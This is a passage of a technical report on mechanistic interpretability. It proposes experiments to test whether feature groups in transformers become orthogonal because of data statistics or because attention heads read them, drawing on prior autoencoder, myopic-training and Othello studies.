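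Fel, Kowal and Byun describe a newer method in *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*. It uses networks that rebuild an activation from a few active blocks, each with several dimensions, and it does not depend on similar directions. In an image classifier, one block represented the orientation of a curve. A curve at a given place has only one orientation, so the possible orientations form a feature group.

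In DINOv3, a larger vision model, Fel and colleagues found about 32,000 concepts. They allowed each concept a subspace of up to 16 dimensions, but most effectively used only two to four. Their post does not report the angles between these subspaces. However, even at two dimensions each, 32,000 mutually orthogonal subspaces would need 64,000 dimensions, many times more than the model has, so most of them cannot be orthogonal to all the others.

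The same limit applies to language models if they have many small feature groups. Huang and Hahn think this is likely, and suggest that a variable such as sentiment might need only a tiny subspace. Their smallest blocks have 32 dimensions, so a single block could contain several such groups at any angle to one another. GPT-2 Small can hold at most 384 mutually orthogonal two-dimensional groups, and any further group could not be orthogonal to all of them.

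## Experiments that would separate the explanations

Most of the results so far fit both views, because nearly every feature in those experiments had a reader. The views predict different outcomes for a feature group that no attention head reads. Under the default view, training should still move this group into an orthogonal subspace, as long as its features occur together with those of other groups. Under the reader view, its overlap with other groups should stay close to the level set by the random starting weights and the architecture. If an MLP layer or the output matrix also counts as a reader, the group should separate wherever either of them uses it.

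The designs in this section are this report's own proposals, except where the text credits a study.

### The missing autoencoder experiment

The autoencoder experiments differ in their data and in what reads the features:

| Data | No reader beyond reconstruction | Attention head on some features |
|---|---|---|
| Independent features | Elhage and colleagues: small clusters in orthogonal subspaces, with arbitrary membership | Franco and colleagues: the features the head reads become orthogonal to the rest |
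| Exclusive groups | Huang and Hahn: each group gets its own subspace in most runs | No result among the works discussed here |

Only the empty cell, which combines exclusive groups with a head, would show what happens when the data and the head favor different arrangements. With independent features, the data don't determine which features share a subspace, so they can't conflict with the head. With exclusive groups and no head, every group has the same kind of reader.

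In Huang and Hahn's run with too little space, groups of 5, 15, 5 and 15 features were placed in ten dimensions, and the two groups of 15 shared a subspace. A new experiment would add a head that reads only one of those two groups. Adding a head to their standard case would show little, because its two groups of 20 were already orthogonal without one.

Franco and colleagues' set-up needs little change for this. They specify what the head should attend to with a table of numbers T:

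target score = Σ_ij T_ij f_i g_j

Here f_i is the strength of feature i in the attending vector, and g_j that of feature j in a candidate. If T_ii is the same positive number for all 15 features of one group and every other entry of T is zero, the head must attend to a candidate with the same member of that group, much as an induction head matches tokens.

The two groups of 15 have identical statistics, so if the group the head reads consistently moves into its own subspace, data statistics alone can't explain the separation. If the two groups still share a subspace, requiring the head to read one of them wasn't enough to separate it.

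A head also gives its features more weight in the total loss, and that extra weight could produce the same result without attention. An experimenter could check this by training another autoencoder with no head and a larger penalty for reconstruction errors in that group. The head might also struggle to learn, because each feature in a group of 15 is on in only 5% of inputs, and Franco and colleagues' head stopped aligning with its features when they were on in less than about 4%. Including a matching candidate in every training example would give the head enough to learn from.

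### Why a group without a reader is hard to find

Removing attention heads from a transformer leaves a group's other readers in place. The MLP layers and the output matrix receive the whole residual stream, and each normalisation step depends on the stream's length. If every reader is removed, training may no longer lead the network to represent the group at all.

Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, explain why a network might still represent information that doesn't help it predict the next token. They divide the training gradient into three parts, relative to the activation at a given layer and position:

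- Direct learning: the gradient comes from the prediction at the same position.
- Pre-caching: the gradient comes from predictions at later positions, and reaches the activation through attention.
- Circuit sharing: the gradient bypasses this activation but changes the weights that compute it, because a transformer uses the same weights at every position.

Because of circuit sharing, a feature that is useful at one position can also appear at positions where nothing reads it.

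*Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) gives an example of information that is rarely used. A two-layer transformer received a number x and a switch at each position. It had to output the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten positions if the switch was on, and the current x otherwise. The value of sin(10x) at a position is therefore useful only to later positions, but the network computed it at that position even when the switch was on only 1% of the time. At that rate, there is a 90% chance that no later position will need the value.

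In a network trained with the switch on 30% of the time, the sine of the current number was still present after the last layer, where the prediction didn't need it and no later attention head could read it. Wu and colleagues describe such values as leftovers in separate one-dimensional subspaces, but they base this on correlations with individual entries of the activation and don't report the angles between these subspaces.

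Unread information can therefore persist, but an earlier layer did read this value. A group can refute the reader view only if no attention head read it in any layer at any time in training.

### Four tests on transformers

All four tests would measure the overlap between a group's subspace and those of other groups, and compare it with the overlap in untrained networks of the same architecture. The comparison needs several untrained networks because starting weights vary. *Transformers learn factored representations* reports a suitable baseline, a 90% range from an ensemble of randomly initialized networks.

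| Test | Result against the default view | Result against the reader view |
|---|---|---|
| Block the gradient from the heads that read a group | The group remains decodable, but its overlap stays at the untrained level | Overlap falls as far as it does without the block |
| Follow checkpoints | Overlap starts to fall only after a head reads the group | Overlap falls before any head reads the group |
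| Compare used and unused groups | Only the used groups fall below the untrained level | Unused groups fall as far as used ones |
| Vary the width | Only groups that a head reads fall below the untrained level, whatever the width | Groups fall equally far at each width, whether or not a head reads them |

### Blocking the gradient from a head

The first test would let a head read the residual stream but prevent training from rearranging the features for its benefit. The head would compute its attention score as

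sg(r)ᵀ W_QK sg(s)

where sg, short for stop-gradient, returns its input unchanged but sends no gradient back through it. The QK matrix still learns, so the head can adapt to wherever the features are.

Wu and colleagues introduced a broader gradient block called myopic training. In every attention head, it prevents the loss at one position from changing the activations at earlier positions. The matrices that produce keys and values (the vectors a head uses to score and copy earlier positions) still learn, because they operate on a detached copy of the earlier activations. Gradients also still flow through the attending position's own activations.

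A GPT-2-sized network trained this way reached a loss of 3.40, compared with 3.28 for ordinary training and 5.33 for a network whose heads received no information from earlier positions. The network could therefore use most of the available context even though training never adjusted earlier activations to help later predictions. Blocking only a few heads should raise the loss even less.

The closest published study to this test is by Rofin and colleagues, who used myopic training to find out which features still emerge. In one of their toy tasks, the first half of each sequence was random, and the second half repeated the tokens that had most often followed "A". Solving this task takes a two-layer circuit like the one behind an induction head, and myopic networks never learned the task. In the first half, probes for "the previous token is A" did worst when the researchers combined myopic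 training with separate weights for the two halves, which also removed circuit sharing.

This result shows the main confound of the first test, which is that a block can prevent a feature from forming, leaving no angle to measure. Probe accuracy can't replace the overlap measurement, because a probe can compensate for overlap between features, and a weak feature can be hard to probe even if it is orthogonal to the others.

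Natural text reduces the problem because the previous token also helps predict the next one directly. Rofin and colleagues trained small transformers on children's stories and found that the block raised the loss from 2.53 to 3.29, but probes could still decode parts of speech and grammatical roles about as well as before. Groups like these would survive the block, but only because the network uses them for the current prediction. The test would show whether being read by a head caused the orthogonality, but it couldn't rule out MLP layers or the output matrix as the cause.

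Where the gradient is stopped also matters. Rofin and colleagues describe stopping it after the network has computed the keys and values, which also prevents the key and value matrices from learning from later predictions. The proposed test needs Wu and colleagues' version, because a head must be able to learn to read a group before the test can show what happens when it does.

Several heads may read the same group, so blocking one might change nothing. The experimenter should block every head whose attention scores depend on the group and compare the result with that of blocking the same number of unrelated heads.

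### Whether the angle or the reader comes first

A checkpoint study would track how much the group overlaps with other groups, and how much each head depends on the group, over the course of training. The experimenter can measure this dependence by replacing the group's content with content from another text and recording how the head's attention scores change.

Published checkpoint studies cover parts of this comparison. *Transformers learn factored representations* tracks the overlap as it falls. Franco and colleagues track how attention scores in Pythia come to depend on a few directions, but they don't measure features. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* tracks the overlap while the model develops a way to handle unfamiliar tasks, but it doesn't show when a particular head begins to read a particular group.

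The spacing between checkpoints could be a problem. In Franco and colleagues' toy network, a feature moved soon after one of the head's singular vectors settled. The Pythia checkpoints they used are 1,000 steps apart, so they would not show a delay of a few hundred steps. Researchers could train a small transformer for this purpose and save its weights more often.

The overlap for the previous token may be low as soon as an early head starts copying that token, because the head can write to only a small part of the residual stream. Randomly rotating the copying head's output in the trained network and measuring the overlap again gives a baseline for this effect. This is a better baseline than an untrained network, whose heads don't yet attend specifically to the previous position. Only an overlap below the rotated baseline would need another explanation.

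The main confound is that the head and the angle could both change because the network has begun to predict repeated text well, so the order of the changes doesn't establish cause. The experimenter can address this by controlling when the reader appears. The first phase of training would use text with no repeated words or phrases, so an induction head would do little to improve prediction, but the previous token would still help predict the next one. The second phase would add repetition. If the overlap falls during the first phase, the induction head can't have caused the fall. If it falls only in the second, a control run should add text of another kind at the same point, to check whether the change of data was responsible.

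Another way to delay a head is to freeze its weights and block the gradient that passes through it to the features, then lift both restrictions at a chosen step. Freezing alone isn't enough because a head with fixed random weights still affects the output, so the features still receive a gradient through it.

Franco and colleagues trained a head on frozen features and proved a theorem about features that change while the QK matrix stays fixed, but they didn't train a network's features while holding its head fixed.

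### Comparing used and unused groups

Othello is a natural case for the third test. Two players take turns placing pieces on a 64-square board. Each square is empty, black or white, so these three states form a feature group. Rofin and colleagues trained a transformer to predict legal moves in randomly generated games, then compared squares that affect which moves are legal next with squares that don't.

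Probes decoded both kinds of squares, but decoded the relevant ones better in every layer. To find out why, the researchers retrained the network from the same starting weights, with the data in the same order. At each step, they estimated how much each part of the gradient moved a feature towards its final form. The table gives 95% confidence intervals for the totals, where positive numbers mean that part of the gradient helped form the feature.

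| Part of the gradient | Squares relevant to the next move | Irrelevant squares |
|---|---|---|
| Direct learning | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Pre-caching | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Circuit sharing | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |

The network represented currently irrelevant squares because they helped later predictions, and because it used the same weights in situations where those squares mattered. Overlap would be easy to measure in this network, but the measurement wouldn't show whether orthogonal subspaces arise without a reader. A square that doesn't matter now may matter a few moves later, so its group does have readers.

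An artificial language could include a feature that attention heads have no reason to read. Suppose every word comes in two colors and two sizes, all equally common and chosen at random. When a word recurs, its color at the first occurrence determines which word follows, while its size never affects anything. Color and size are then equally common, but a head has a reason to read only color.

The network starts with a different random vector for each combination of word, color and size. The difference between large and small words can therefore survive training because nothing removes it, especially without weight decay. If the reader view is right, the overlap between size and the words themselves should stay near its starting level. If it falls as far as the overlap between color and the words, that would be evidence against the reader view. The network needs separate input and output tables,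 because with a shared table the output layer would read size when scoring the next token.

Matching the variance is harder because training will probably strengthen color and leave size weak. Noise affects the estimated direction of a weak feature more. It would help to increase the starting difference between sizes, or to compare checkpoints where color and size account for similar shares of the variance.

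Even if size became orthogonal to the words, the cause might be a head that reads words. Variation in size would interfere with that head, so training could make size orthogonal to the words even though nothing uses size. This would refute the claim that each group needs its own reader, but a reader would still have caused the orthogonality. Repeating the experiment with that head's gradient blocked would test this explanation, unless an MLP layer or the output matrix has the same effect.

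In a finished language model, the experimenter has to identify unused groups by their effects. Rofin and colleagues provide a useful measure. They remove a feature at one position and compare the model's predictions before and after:

Q = total change in later predictions / change in the next-token prediction

The change in later predictions has to pass through attention, since nothing else carries information between positions. A feature that barely affects either number is a candidate for the unused group. Q alone can't identify such features, because a ratio can be high or low even when both effects are tiny. A low Q also doesn't rule out that attention uses the feature, because the feature at the attending position can affect where a head attends.

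Rofin and colleagues calculated Q for sparse autoencoder features in Gemma 2 2B. Features with unusually high or low Q were more likely to concern code or other formal structure, so groups of used and unused features could differ in content even when matched on frequency and variance. Q also describes only the finished model, so it can't rule out a reader that existed earlier in training and then disappeared. The artificial language avoids both problems.

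### Varying the width

Members of a group share dimensions because space is scarce. With more room, they can also become orthogonal to each other, as some did in Huang and Hahn's autoencoder. An explanation based on scarcity therefore predicts that as the residual stream gets wider, overlap within groups will shrink and there will be less pressure to separate groups, since features from different groups no longer need to be mixed.

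Widening the residual stream also reduces the overlap between groups by chance. Making it four times as wide cuts the expected overlap of two random planes to a quarter. The experimenter therefore needs a new set of untrained networks as a baseline at each width, and should measure how far training moves the overlap below that baseline.

A smaller effect in wider networks wouldn't by itself favor the default view. Features that start nearly orthogonal also interfere less with an attention head, so there is less pressure during training to separate them. A more useful experiment would compare groups that a head reads with groups that it doesn't, at the same width. The color and size tags could supply both kinds of group.

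*Transformers learn factored representations* found factored activations even in transformers with far more dimensions than they needed, so a shortage of dimensions is unlikely to be the whole explanation, although factoring was less sharp in wider RNNs. The output layer read every factor in all these networks, so they can't be used to compare factors that are read with factors that aren't.

The main confound is that width rarely changes alone. Wider transformers often have more or larger heads, and the scale of the starting weights can affect whether training reorganizes the features. The experimenter should keep the number and size of the heads fixed and test several starting scales at each width.

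Changing the number of groups in the data avoids most of these problems. For example, the artificial language could give each word two, ten or fifty random tags, only some of which would affect later words, while the network stays the same. If scarcity causes the separation, adding tags should increase the pressure on both kinds to separate until there is no room to keep them all apart. If a reading head causes it, the tags that affect later words should separate first and keep their own subspaces longest. Giving each combination of word and tags its own token would make the vocabulary enormous, so the experimenter would have to build each input vector by adding one learned vector for the word and one for each tag.
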